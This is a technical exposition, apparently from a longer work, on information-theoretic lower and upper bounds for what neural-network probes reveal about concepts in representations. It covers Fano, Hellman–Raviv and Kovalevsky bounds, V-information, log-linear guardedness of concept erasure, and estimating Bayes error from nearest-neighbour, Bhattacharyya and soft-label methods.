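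The 5% risk can be divided unequally among the layers. Someone who expects a particular layer to do best can assign half of the risk to it before seeing any test scores. A 55% result on that layer then gives a lower bound of 0.0011 bits. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids the correction and keeps the bound at 0.0015 bits. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, using 100 random seeds per probe design, validation loss for selection and test loss for comparison.

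Roth found that choosing the best model configuration on test data raised AUROC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best random seed raised it by 0.045. Fitting a scaler on all the data, a mistake textbooks warn against, changed it by at most 0.005. The inflation from picking the best seed disappeared by about 5,000 examples. The datasets were ordinary tabular ones, so the exact figures may not carry over to activations.

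Yen's results show how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change a p-value. Yen compared a probe with random directions in activation space at 21 layers. At layer 18, the p-value for the probe's advantage was 0.046 before a Holm correction, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, and 0.93 after it. Only the last layer remained significant, and only under two of the three ways of drawing the random directions.

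### Class frequencies and wrong labels

The bound also contains H(C), and unless the experimenter fixed the class frequencies, H(C) is an estimate too. If 46% of 2,000 labels are "female", the estimated entropy is 0.9954 bits. If half of the 5% risk goes to this estimate, the Hoeffding limit allows a share as low as 43.0%, with an entropy of 0.9857 bits. The difference of 0.0097 bits is larger than the largest bound a probe with 55% accuracy could give on balanced labels. With 20,000 labels, the difference is 0.0025 bits. Class frequencies don't depend on the probe, so one can estimate them from every labelled example, including the training set. One can also draw equal numbers from each class and state the result for a balanced population.

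The effect of wrong labels depends on how they arise. If an annotator's mistakes are random, and unrelated to the representation once the true label is known, then by the data processing inequality R carries no more information about the noisy label than about the true one. The bound therefore stays valid but is too low. If 5% of balanced binary labels are flipped at random, a probe that is 90% accurate will appear to be 86% accurate, and its bound will fall from 0.531 to 0.416 bits.

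Labels produced by another model are riskier, because that model's mistakes depend on the text, and the probe may learn to predict them. The safe correction is to add the share of wrong labels to the measured error. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the 86% probe has an error of at most 19% and a bound of 0.30 bits. The same correction reduces the bound for a 55% probe to zero.

Finding the share of wrong labels requires checking labels by hand, and the share can be high for rare classes. Yen used an automatic classifier to flag claims in which a language model had overridden its source text. Under two ordinary prompts, the classifier flagged 13 claims, but only two were real overrides by Yen's case-by-case account.

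### Memorisation and control tasks

The limit in *Reasoning as State Transition* on how far memorisation can raise training accuracy, mentioned in the previous section, has a short derivation. When the representation carries nothing about N random, balanced binary labels and the probe's parameters hold at most P bits, an average uncertainty of at least 1 − P/N bits per label remains. Fano's inequality requires h(e) to be at least that large for the average error e, and Pinsker's inequality turns the result into

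expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2/2)·P/N).

The right-hand side reaches 100% once P is 0.72 times N. For the 20,000 training examples in *Reasoning as State Transition*'s logic puzzles, that is about 14,400 bits, or 900 parameters of 16 bits each. Most probes have more parameters than that, although their effective capacity may be much smaller than their storage, so the formula rarely makes training accuracy usable. Measuring accuracy on fresh test labels avoids the problem for a probe of any size, because the parameters cannot have stored labels that were not used in training.

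A probe can memorise individual words and still do well in held-out testing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. These scores come from held-out sentences, but most words in those sentences also occur in the training data. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and they prefer probes with higher selectivity.

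Low selectivity doesn't invalidate a lower bound on information, because the representation identifies the word and the word carries information about the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, makes the related point that using random tags doesn't guarantee that a representation lacks the information needed for the control task. Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a criterion and recommend the most accurate probe available, because it gives the tightest bound.

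Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They correctly note that a probe's cross-entropy loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits the true posterior closely. But a close fit cannot push the expected loss on new data below H(C|R), so it cannot create information. The dispute is about how to compare representations and does not affect the validity of the lower bound.

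Control tasks are still useful for finding where the information comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, so they used information beyond position. If the concern is that a probe recalls particular words, one can instead test it on words that never occur in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this and argues that it makes control tasks unnecessary.

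Randomly initialised networks serve a similar purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on BERT with probes on 100 random reinitialisations of it. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance, but none did significantly better than those on the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

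*Reasoning as State Transition* reports that its random network stays close to majority guessing. This holds for the true-or-false tasks, where the network scored 51% to 54%, but it scored 57.2% on one four-way deduction task, where guessing gives 25%. By the Fano bound, 57.2% accuracy corresponds to about 0.34 of the label's 2 bits. The probing method also trains some input embeddings, so these bits are in the activations computed with those embeddings. After an erasure, an adversary can use the remaining bits whether they come from training or from the input.

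Finally, the bound applies only to the population from which the test examples come. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes for malicious prompts with a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On the same splits, this classifier scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The activations on those datasets carry information about maliciousness, but much of it may come from vocabulary that separates these particular collections of prompts. A population in which harmless and malicious prompts share their vocabulary needs its own test set and bound.

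## The Hellman–Raviv and Kovalevsky upper bounds on information

After an erasure, the engineer wants to know how much information could still be left, and no lower bound can answer that. An upper bound on I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R) needs a minimum for the conditional entropy. If even the best possible classifier makes mistakes at rate e*, some uncertainty about the label must remain. The Hellman–Raviv bound puts that uncertainty, in bits, at no less than twice the Bayes error, so

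I(C;R) ≤ H(C) − 2e*.

With balanced binary labels and a Bayes error e* of 10%, the representation holds at most 0.8 bits about the label. The formula requires e*, but a trained probe's error may be higher, and using it instead would then make the bound too low.

### The proof for two classes

Take one value of R and let p be the posterior probability of one of the two labels. The MAP rule errs there with probability min(p, 1−p), and the remaining uncertainty is h(p). At p = 0 and p = 1 both are zero. At p = ½ the error is one half and the entropy is 1 bit, exactly twice as much. Between these points the error follows straight lines, while the entropy curve is concave, so it lies above any straight line that joins two of its points. Hence

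min(p, 1−p) ≤ h(p)/2

for every p. At p = 0.9, for instance, the error is 0.1 and half the entropy is 0.234. Averaging both sides over R gives e* ≤ H(C|R)/2.

For the toy table from the first section, the bound is 0.971 − 0.44 = 0.531 bits, while the representation carries 0.2755 bits.

Hellman and Raviv wanted to bound error using conditional entropy, whereas probing uses their inequality to bound information using error. In pattern recognition, the probabilities may be known while the error rate is impractical to calculate. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi had already shown that e* ≤ H(C|R), and they tightened his bound by a factor of two. For probing, this doubles the amount subtracted from H(C). At 10% error with balanced binary labels, it lowers the upper bound on information from 0.9 bits to 0.8.

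### More than two classes

Hellman and Raviv extend the result one label at a time, using the grouping rule for entropy. Under this rule, merging two labels into one lowers the entropy by the probability of the merged label times the entropy of the choice between the two original labels.

Suppose the inequality holds for m labels, and take a posterior a₁, …, aₘ₊₁ whose largest entry is the last. Merge the last two entries into s = aₘ + aₘ₊₁. The merged posterior has m labels and s is its largest entry, so by assumption

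1 − s ≤ ½·H(a₁, …, aₘ₋₁, s).

Within the merged pair, aₘ/s is the smaller of two probabilities that add up to one. The two-class inequality gives aₘ/s ≤ ½·h(aₘ/s), or, after multiplying by s,

aₘ ≤ ½·s·h(aₘ/s).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 − aₘ₊₁ on the left, which is the error at this value of R. The right-hand sides sum to half the entropy of the full posterior, by the grouping rule. The inequality therefore holds for m+1 labels, and by induction for any number.

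For the posterior (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), merging the last two entries gives (0.2, 0.8). The two inequalities are 0.2 ≤ 0.361 and 0.3 ≤ 0.382, and their sum is 0.5 ≤ 0.743. The entropy of the original posterior is 1.486 bits, twice the right-hand side of the sum.

### Independent discoveries

Before Hellman and Raviv, V. A. Kovalevsky published a more general bound in a 1965 Russian volume on reading machines and pattern recognition, printed in Kiev. Baladová (1966) proved in *Minimum of Average Conditional Entropy for Given Minimum Probability of Error* that the smallest possible conditional entropy is exactly 2e* bits when e* is at most one half. She explains in a footnote that she found Kovalevsky's solution, which lacks this restriction, while preparing her paper for print, and published anyway because her method was different.

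Chu and Chueh published the straight-line bound in the same year. Tebbe and Dwyer rederived Kovalevsky's version in *Uncertainty and the probability of error* (1968). Hellman and Raviv acknowledged in 1970 that Gallager, as well as Chu and Chueh, had already covered more than two classes, and offered their induction as an alternative proof. Feder and Merhav rederived the tight bound in 1994 as a converse to Fano's inequality. Hu and Xing remark that researchers still disagree about who was first, although some credit Kovalevsky.

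### Kovalevsky's piecewise linear bound

Above an error of one half the straight line 2e* is too low, and finding the true minimum takes two steps.

For a single value of R, let q be the largest posterior probability. Moving probability from a less likely label to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, and only the cap at q limits this. The posterior with the lowest entropy therefore gives probability q to as many labels as possible and the remainder to one more. For q = 0.4, it is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with an entropy of 1.522 bits. When q = 1/k, k labels are equally likely, the error is 1 − 1/k and the entropy is log2 k.

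For a single posterior, the least entropy plotted against the error forms a chain of arches that meet at the even choices. Different values of R can have different posteriors, and averaging two points on the plot gives a point on the straight line between them. The line between neighbouring even choices lies below the arch, so a mixture of the two has less entropy than a single posterior with the same error. These lines get steeper from left to right, so mixing even choices that are farther apart cannot lower the average further. Sason and Verdú describe the result as the lower convex envelope of the arches.

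Written out, for e* between 1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(k+1),

H(C|R) ≥ log2 k + k(k+1)·log2((k+1)/k)·(e* − (k−1)/k).

The upper bound on I(C;R) is H(C) minus the right-hand side. These are the first corners:

| Bayes error | Equally likely labels | Kovalevsky minimum for H(C∣R), bits | Hellman–Raviv minimum, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1.585 | 1.333 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
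| 4/5 | 5 | 2.322 | 1.6 |

Suppose four classes are balanced and the Bayes error is 60%. Then k = 2 and the slope of the segment is 6 × 0.585 = 3.51, so the remaining uncertainty is at least 1 + 3.51 × 0.1 = 1.351 bits. The label has 2 bits of entropy, so R carries at most 0.649 bits about it. The Hellman–Raviv upper bound is 0.8 bits, and the Fano lower bound is 0.078 bits.

Unlike Fano's inequality, the formula does not contain the number of classes, which affects the upper bound only through H(C). Ho and Verdú's *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability* extends the formula to labels that can take infinitely many values.

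### The representation that reaches the bound

When the Bayes error e* is at most one half, the most informative representation determines the label for some inputs and leaves two equally likely labels for the rest, which are a fraction 2e* of all inputs. At a Bayes error of 10%, it determines the label for 80% of inputs and leaves two equally likely labels for the other 20%. When the error is above one half, it doesn't determine the label for any input. Each input has either k or k+1 equally likely labels, with k as in the formula. In the example with 60% error, 40% of inputs have two equally likely labels and 60% have three.

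Mixing certainty with choices among three equally likely options would also produce error rates below one half, but with more uncertainty for the same error rate. A three-way choice leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty for an error rate of two thirds, or 2.38 bits per unit of error, compared with 2 for a coin toss.

Hledík and colleagues prove that these mixtures are optimal with two operations that turn any representation into one of them without changing its error. Apply them to a representation whose posterior is always (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for labels A, B and C:

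1. Split the posterior into even choices. A alone gets 20% of the inputs, A or B gets 20%, and all three labels get 60%. The overall label frequencies and the error of 50% stay the same, but the average entropy falls from 1.486 to 1.151 bits.
2. Even out the number of candidates. Take B out of the three-way choice and add it to the inputs that had A alone. Now every input leaves exactly two candidates, A or B on 60% of inputs and A or C on 40%. The error is still 50%, and the entropy has fallen to 1 bit.

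The second operation lowers the entropy whenever two groups of inputs with the same MAP guess differ by more than one candidate. When neither operation applies, the entropy is at its minimum. Because the procedure ends in a joint distribution, it proves that the bound is attainable as well as valid. With balanced classes, one can always build such a representation by using every possible set of k candidates equally often.

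### A smoother bound, and attempts to improve it

A weaker inequality often replaces Kovalevsky's because it has no cases to distinguish:

H(C|R) ≥ −log2(1−e*).

The proof starts with the entropy at a single value r of R, which is the average of −log2 P(c|r) over the labels. No label's probability exceeds the largest one, so this entropy is at least −log2 of the largest. The largest probability averages 1−e* over R, and −log2 is convex, so the conditional entropy is at least −log2(1−e*).

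In 2006 Santhi and Vardy presented the same inequality as e* ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(C|R)) in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*. They point out that Hellman and Raviv's upper bound on the error, half the conditional entropy, can exceed 100% when there are many classes. If 16 labels are equally likely whatever R is, Hellman and Raviv's bound is 2, while Santhi and Vardy's is 15/16, the exact error. For two classes, Santhi and Vardy's bound is looser, up to 1.39 times as large as Hellman and Raviv's. At 10% error, using it would raise the upper bound on information about a balanced binary label from 0.8 to 0.848 bits.

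Kovalevsky's bound is at least as strong as the Hellman–Raviv and Santhi–Vardy bounds. It agrees with the Santhi–Vardy bound, −log2(1−e*), at the corners and lies above it everywhere else, because straight segments between points on a convex curve lie above the curve. In an example by Sason and Verdú, the joint table for three labels and three observations is a magic square divided by 45, so the labels are balanced. The Bayes error is 46.7% and the conditional entropy is 1.372 bits. From that entropy, Hellman–Raviv limits the error to 68.6%, Santhi–Vardy to 61.4% and Kovalevsky to 60.6%. Probing goes from error to information instead. The error of 46.7% puts the information between 0.12 and 0.65 bits, and the true value is 0.21 bits.

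Santhi and Vardy's proof contains a stronger result than the one they emphasize. It shows that a classifier that draws its guess at random from the posterior has an error of at most 1 − 2^(−H(C|R)), even though this error is larger than the Bayes error. In the toy table it is 31.2%, so the conditional entropy is at least −log2(0.688) = 0.540 bits and the information is at most 0.431 bits, a tighter bound than the 0.531 bits that follows from the Bayes error.

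Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Panangaden, in *Probability of Error in Information-Hiding Protocols*, study how well an attacker can guess who sent an anonymous message. They replace the induction in both proofs with a check at the corner points, which are the posteriors uniform over some k classes. Any posterior is a mixture of corner points whose errors average to its own error, so a concave function of the posterior that is at least as large as the error at every corner point is at least as large everywhere. Half the entropy meets this condition because ½·log2 k ≥ 1 − 1/k for every whole number k, with equality only at k = 1 and k = 2. The function 1 − 2^(−H) also meets it, with equality at every corner point.

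Even so, the Santhi–Vardy bound is usually loose after averaging over R. If half of the inputs determine a binary label and the other half leave both labels equally likely, the conditional entropy is 0.5 bits, but the bound gives only −log2(1−0.25) = 0.415. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues tighten the bound when the probability of each observation given each label is known. They find the largest ratio, over all possible label frequencies, between the actual Bayes error and the Santhi–Vardy upper bound on it, and multiply that upper bound by the ratio. For the anonymity protocol Crowds, with eight possible senders on a small network, the ratio is 0.925, so a Bayes error of one half implies at least 1.12 bits of remaining uncertainty instead of 1. The method is of little use for activations, because anyone who knew those probabilities and the class frequencies could calculate the mutual information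 directly.

### Both edges for a balanced binary label

For two equally frequent labels, Fano's inequality and the Hellman–Raviv bound confine the information to

1 − h(e*) ≤ I(C;R) ≤ 1 − 2e*.

| Bayes error | Least information, bits | Most information, bits | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.980 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.900 | 0.186 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.800 | 0.269 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.600 | 0.322 |
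| 30% | 0.119 | 0.400 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is h(e*) − 2e*. Its derivative, log2((1−e*)/e*) − 2, is zero when a correct guess is four times as likely as a wrong one, which is an error of 20%. The gap is widest there, at log2 5 − 2 ≈ 0.322 bits.

The ratio between the upper and lower bounds is greatest near chance accuracy, which is where a successful erasure should end up. If the best possible accuracy exceeds one half by d, the upper bound is 2d and the lower bound is about 2.885·d². At 55% accuracy the upper bound is nearly 14 times the lower. Two edits can both leave a Bayes error of 45% but different amounts of information. If an edit leaves a faint trace of gender in every biography, so that the best guess is right 55% of the time on each, 0.007 bits remain. If it instead removes gender completely from 90%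 of biographies and leaves it fully recoverable in the other 10%, 0.1 bits remain, all from that 10%.

The ranges for different error rates also overlap. If the best possible accuracy were 56% after one erasure and 63% after another, the first would leave between 0.010 and 0.12 bits and the second between 0.049 and 0.26. Thai and Dall'Arno (2025), in *On Shor's conjecture on the accessible information of quantum dichotomies*, combine the two inequalities into a test of which representation carries more information. For balanced binary labels, a representation with Bayes error e₁ is certain to carry at least as much information as one with e₂ if h(e₁) ≤ 2e₂. By this test, a representation would have to allow about 70% accuracy to be certain to carry at least as much information as the one that allows 56%.

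Thai and Dall'Arno also correct a claim, made in several papers on quantum information, that a more accurate best guess always means more information when the label and the observation each have two values. The two diagnostic tests in the first section are a counterexample. Restricting R to two values does narrow the range considerably, because R then cannot have two values that settle the label and a third that leaves a coin toss. At 10% error on balanced labels, the most informative two-valued R carries 0.610 bits. One of its values makes the label certain, and the other leaves odds of five to one.

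Hu and Xing had derived the same limit for a binary classifier's predictions and describe it as generally tighter than Kovalevsky's. It is tighter for I(C;Ĉ) because Ĉ has two values, but it is not a valid upper bound on I(C;R) when R is a vector of activations. In the 10% case, R could carry up to 0.8 bits.

Knowing where the mistakes occur can narrow the range. Hellman and Raviv consider a classifier that abstains whenever its larger posterior is below a threshold t. On the inputs it accepts, the posteriors lie in the steep part of the entropy curve, so each unit of error implies at least h(t)/(1−t) bits of uncertainty instead of 2. With t = 0.8, the factor is 3.61. In the toy table, this classifier accepts r1 and r3, where its errors make up 10% of all cases, and abstains on r2, where guessing would add another 12%. Applying the factor of 3.61 to the accepted inputs and 2 to the rest gives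 H(C|R) ≥ 0.361 + 0.240 = 0.601 bits, which lowers the upper bound on the information from 0.531 to 0.370 bits. The calculation requires the true posteriors, which a probe's confidence only estimates.

### Bayes error at chance

The two bounds in the binary table are both zero at an error of 50%. More generally, if M balanced classes have a Bayes error of 1 − 1/M, the error of blind guessing, then R carries no information about the label. This follows from Kovalevsky's bound, because the error is at the corner with k = M, where H(C|R) is at least log2 M, the label's full entropy.

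This also follows directly, because the largest of M posterior probabilities is never below 1/M. If its average over R is 1/M, it must equal 1/M for almost every value of R, so all M labels are equally likely given that value.

For more than two classes, the Hellman–Raviv bound alone cannot establish that chance-level error means zero information. With M classes, it still allows log2 M − 2(1−1/M) bits at chance, which is 0.252 for three classes, 0.5 for four and 1.52 for ten.

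An error close to chance limits the information less tightly than an error exactly at chance. Just below the chance error, Kovalevsky's upper bound grows in proportion to the advantage over guessing, with the slope of the last segment. For four balanced classes this slope is 4.98, so a best possible accuracy of 26% instead of 25% allows up to 0.05 bits, while Fano's lower bound is only 0.0004 bits. Sason and Verdú prove that the upper and lower limits on the conditional entropy coincide only when R determines the label, or when the classes are balanced and R is independent of the label. The second case requires balance because, with an 80/20 split, Baladová's construction gives a representation that carries 0.322 bits even though its Bayes error equals the majority error of 20%.

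## Why a weak probe gives no upper bound, and how to bound the Bayes error from below

The upper bounds on I(C;R) require a lower bound on the Bayes error e*, but a probe's true error is only an upper bound on e*. If a probe for a balanced binary label has a true error of 45%, e* might be 45%, 20% or zero, so the representation might carry anything from 0.007 bits to 1 bit. Putting 45% into the Hellman–Raviv formula gives 0.1 bits, which is a valid upper bound only if no classifier does better than the probe. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of this probe's error.

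### A parity label that linear probes miss

Let R have two independent coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, and let C, the parity or exclusive-or (XOR) label, record whether they match. The two coordinates together determine C, so e* is zero and I(C;R) is 1 bit. Either coordinate alone gives no information about C.

The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. Training minimises the log-loss, the average of −log2 of the probability the probe gives to the true label. This loss is convex and neither coordinate correlates with the label, so the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. The probe then gives each label a probability of 50% at all four points, so its guesses are random. Substituting their 50% error for e* would give an upper bound of zero bits.

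A linear classifier trained for accuracy can do better, because a straight line can separate one of the four points from the rest and classify three of them correctly. By the Fano bound, 75% accuracy implies that R holds at least 0.189 bits about C. But the best linear accuracy falls toward chance as the label depends on more coordinates. If C records whether an even number of d coordinates equal −1, the best linear classifier scores 62.3% for d = 10 and 54.0% for d = 100, although R still determines the label. Substituting the error at 54% accuracy for the Bayes error would give an "upper bound" of 0.08 bits, when the true value is 1 bit.

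If every linear classifier scored exactly 50% on a balanced label, R would carry no information about C. Both classes would have the same probability on each side of every hyperplane, and by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, two distributions with this property are identical. However, no experiment can establish exact equality for every hyperplane, and the 100-coordinate example shows that a score near chance rules out little.

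### What a failed probe does show

A failed probe supports a claim about its own family of classifiers. In 2020 Xu and colleagues introduced a measure for such claims, V-information, where V is a family of probes that output probabilities. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use it to define what linear erasure achieves. In the present notation,

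H_V(C|R) = the lowest expected log-loss of any probe in V,

I_V(R→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R),

where H_V(C) is the lowest loss without access to R. If V contains every possible probe, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only log-linear models, such as logistic regression, the two-coordinate parity label has a V-information of zero and a mutual information of 1 bit.

V-information cannot exceed mutual information if V includes the constant probe that outputs the label frequencies. Pimentel and colleagues write a probe's expected log-loss as H(C|R) plus the average relative entropy between the true posterior and the probe's output. The second term is never negative, but calculating it requires the true posterior, so a poor log-loss gives no upper bound on I(C;R) either.

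V-information also violates the data processing inequality. Adding the product of the two parity coordinates as a third coordinate leaves the mutual information at 1 bit but raises the linear V-information from zero to 1 bit. A later layer of a network could compute such a product, so a linear probe's failure at one layer doesn't limit what later layers can use.

Ravfogel and colleagues say that an edit guards a representation against a concept, with respect to V, if the V-information after the edit is below some small ε. Log-linear guardedness is the case where V contains log-linear models. If a logistic regression probe fails to predict the concept, that is evidence of log-linear guardedness, although the probe can also fail because it had too few training examples. Ravfogel and colleagues leave guarantees from finite datasets to future work.

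Suppose someone trains a linear classifier with two outputs on guarded representations for another task, such as sentiment. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that its predictions leak less than ε about gender, provided that V contains only log-linear models rounded to output one of two fixed probabilities. A second rounded model that predicts gender from the sentiment prediction can only keep, flip or ignore that prediction. The two models together are therefore equivalent to one rounded linear model applied to the representation, and guardedness already limits what that model can extract about gender to less than ε.

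The theorem does not hold without the rounding. For ordinary log-linear models, the two-coordinate parity label is a counterexample. The V-information about this label is zero, but a line that separates one point from the other three gives a binary output that carries 0.311 bits about the label, and a logistic regression trained on that output can recover all 0.311 bits.

A companion result uses accuracy and needs no rounding. If the concept is balanced and no linear classifier beats guessing at predicting it by ε or more, a binary linear classifier's positive prediction rates for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. For example, if linear probes for gender cannot reach 51% accuracy, a linear sentiment classifier's positive prediction rates for men and women differ by at most two percentage points.

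With more than two outputs, the protection can disappear. A four-class linear classifier can give each quadrant of the plane its own class, and the quadrant determines the parity label. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that whenever hyperplanes divide the space into K regions, each containing only one value of a binary concept, the predictions of some K-class log-linear model reveal almost the full bit. They also tested BERT representations of biographies after an erasure that kept linear gender probes within two percentage points of the majority baseline. Classifiers with four to eight outputs, trained deliberately to reveal gender, recovered almost all of the gender information. Ordinary profession classifiers may leak less, since in the two-output experiments they leaked much less than classifiers trained to reveal gender.

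### Inverting the nearest-neighbour error

A claim about all classifiers requires a lower bound on e*. The classic method uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the training example closest to R. With unlimited training data, this neighbour is so close that it has practically the same posterior as R, and its label is an independent draw from that posterior. The prediction is wrong with probability 1 − Σ P(c|r)².

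With two labels, let x be the MAP rule's error at one value of R. Two independent draws from the posterior disagree with probability 2x(1−x). This function is concave, so its average over R is at most its value at the average error. Writing e_NN for the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule,

e_NN ≤ 2e*(1−e*).

Cover and Hart proved this inequality in the 1960s as a guarantee for the rule, whose limiting error is therefore less than twice the Bayes error. Solving it for e* gives a lower bound:

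e* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2·e_NN))/2.

Suppose two classes are balanced and the limiting error is 0.30. Then e* ≥ (1 − √0.4)/2 ≈ 0.184, and the Hellman–Raviv bound gives I(C;R) ≤ 1 − 2 × 0.184 = 0.632 bits.

For M classes, Sason and Verdú give the Cover–Hart inequality as e_NN ≤ e*(2 − M·e*/(M−1)). Its inverse is

e* ≥ ((M−1)/M)·(1 − √(1 − M·e_NN/(M−1))).

With four classes and the same limiting error of 0.30, e* is at least 0.169.

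For two labels, there is a better bound that skips the Bayes error. Binary entropy satisfies h(p) ≥ 4p(1−p), which is twice the probability that two draws disagree. Hence H(C|R) ≥ 2·e_NN, and

I(C;R) ≤ H(C) − 2·e_NN.

In the example, this lowers the upper bound from 0.632 to 0.40 bits. For the toy table in the first section, where the limiting error is 31.2%, the bound is 0.347 bits and the true value is 0.2755 bits.

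All of these formulas use the limiting error, but an experiment only gives the error for a finite sample. If a point's nearest example is some distance away, their posteriors may be quite different, which usually makes the measured error too high. A lower bound on information remains valid when the error is too high, but here the excess can push the lower bound on e* above e* itself, and the upper bound on information below the true value.

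In high dimensions the excess can be very large. If we add 1,000 coordinates of unit-variance Gaussian noise to the two-coordinate parity example, the squared distance between two examples has a standard deviation of about 90, while belonging to different clusters adds only 4 or 8. With a few thousand examples, the nearest neighbour is almost a random one. If the measured error were 48%, the Cover–Hart inversion would give an upper bound of 0.2 bits, although R still determines the label.

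In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) measured how far estimates of the Bayes error fall from the true value, using simulated data where that value is known. They ran at least 2,500 simulations for each combination of distribution type, number of features and sample size, with true errors between 1% and 49%. Their nearest-neighbour lower bound applies a correction to the error of a vote among several neighbours, and they note that this correction is valid only for infinite samples. On a problem with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 9.6 percentage points below the true error to 5.0 points above it. An overestimate of 5 points makes the upper bound on information 0.1 bits too low. For a lower bound based on a minimum spanning tree, the middle 95% of estimates included values up to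 6.7 points too high.

Wheat and colleagues needed at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features, to keep 95% of an estimator's errors within a range of five points. Activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Reducing them to four before estimating would give a lower bound only on the error from those four, not on the error from all of them.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, found that estimates of the Bayes error were too high on more realistic data. They built simulated tasks, including predicting paper acceptances and company defaults, in which they could calculate the exact probability of each label. They then applied the Cover–Hart bounds and a five-neighbour version to the features. Even with 4,000 cases, the interval between the estimated lower and upper bounds often lay entirely above the true Bayes error. The overestimate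 was clearest in the easiest settings, where the true errors were 3.4% and 2.6%. Removing eight irrelevant features reduced the estimates there, but the intervals remained above the true errors.

### Known densities and the Bhattacharyya bound

If the distribution of R within each class is known, the overlap between the two distributions gives a lower bound without any nearest neighbours. Let p0 and p1 be the two densities. The Bhattacharyya coefficient,

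B = ∫ √(p0(r)·p1(r)) dr,

is 1 when the densities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

Let w0 and w1 be the class frequencies. At each r, the MAP rule picks the larger of w0·p0(r) and w1·p1(r), so the integral of the smaller one is e* and the integral of the larger one is 1 − e*. The product of the two terms is the same as the product of the smaller and the larger, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

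w0·w1·B² ≤ e*(1−e*).

For balanced classes this means e* ≥ (1 − √(1−B²))/2. The better-known Bhattacharyya bound uses the same coefficient to limit the error from above. Sason and Verdú describe this upper bound as a special case of a family of bounds by Hellman and Raviv.

For two balanced Gaussian classes with equal covariance, B depends only on the distance between their means. In this case the Bayes error also has a simple formula, so one can see how much the bound loses:

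| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Bhattacharyya lower bound on e* | Actual e* | Upper bound on information from the Bhattacharyya bound, bits | Upper bound from the actual e*, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 40.1% | 0.246 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 26.5% | 30.9% | 0.470 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 0.795 | 0.683 |

The Bhattacharyya bound is more useful when the covariances differ. The coefficient still has a closed formula, while the Bayes error generally doesn't.

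Nobody knows the densities of real activations. One could fit a Gaussian to each class, but the resulting bound would apply to the fitted Gaussians, not necessarily to the activations. For example, if the label is the parity of three coordinates, both classes have the same mean and covariance. The fitted Gaussians would be identical and B would be 1, which would imply that R holds no information about the label, even though R determines it completely.

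### Soft labels and calibrated probes

Recent estimators avoid modelling R by using soft labels, which give a probability for each label instead of a single answer. If η is the true probability of one of the two values of a binary label, given the input, then the Bayes error is the average over inputs of the smaller of η and 1−η. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, study what happens when the soft labels are imperfect.

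With exact soft labels, an estimate from 2,000 examples will exceed the true Bayes error by more than 1.4 percentage points at most 5% of the time, by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the dimension of the input. If each soft label is instead the average of several people's answers, Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate is on average at or below the true Bayes error. For an input where η is exactly one half, 50 independent answers give an average estimate of 44.4% instead of 50%. An underestimate makes the upper bound on information looser, but the bound still holds.

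People can label texts and images but not activations, so their soft labels estimate the Bayes error given the text. The activations are a function of the text, so the Bayes error given the activations is at least as high, and the error given the text is a valid lower bound. This bound is almost useless for gender in biographies that contain "he" or "she", because the error given the text is close to zero. It also stays the same no matter how much information an erasure removes from the activations.

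A probe's own confidence can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error even if the probe is calibrated. A calibrated probe is correct on, for example, 70% of the inputs to which it gives 70% confidence. Ushio and colleagues consider two balanced classes that never overlap and a predictor that always outputs 50%. The predictor is perfectly calibrated and gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%, but the true value is zero. Logistic regression on the parity label is an example of such a predictor.

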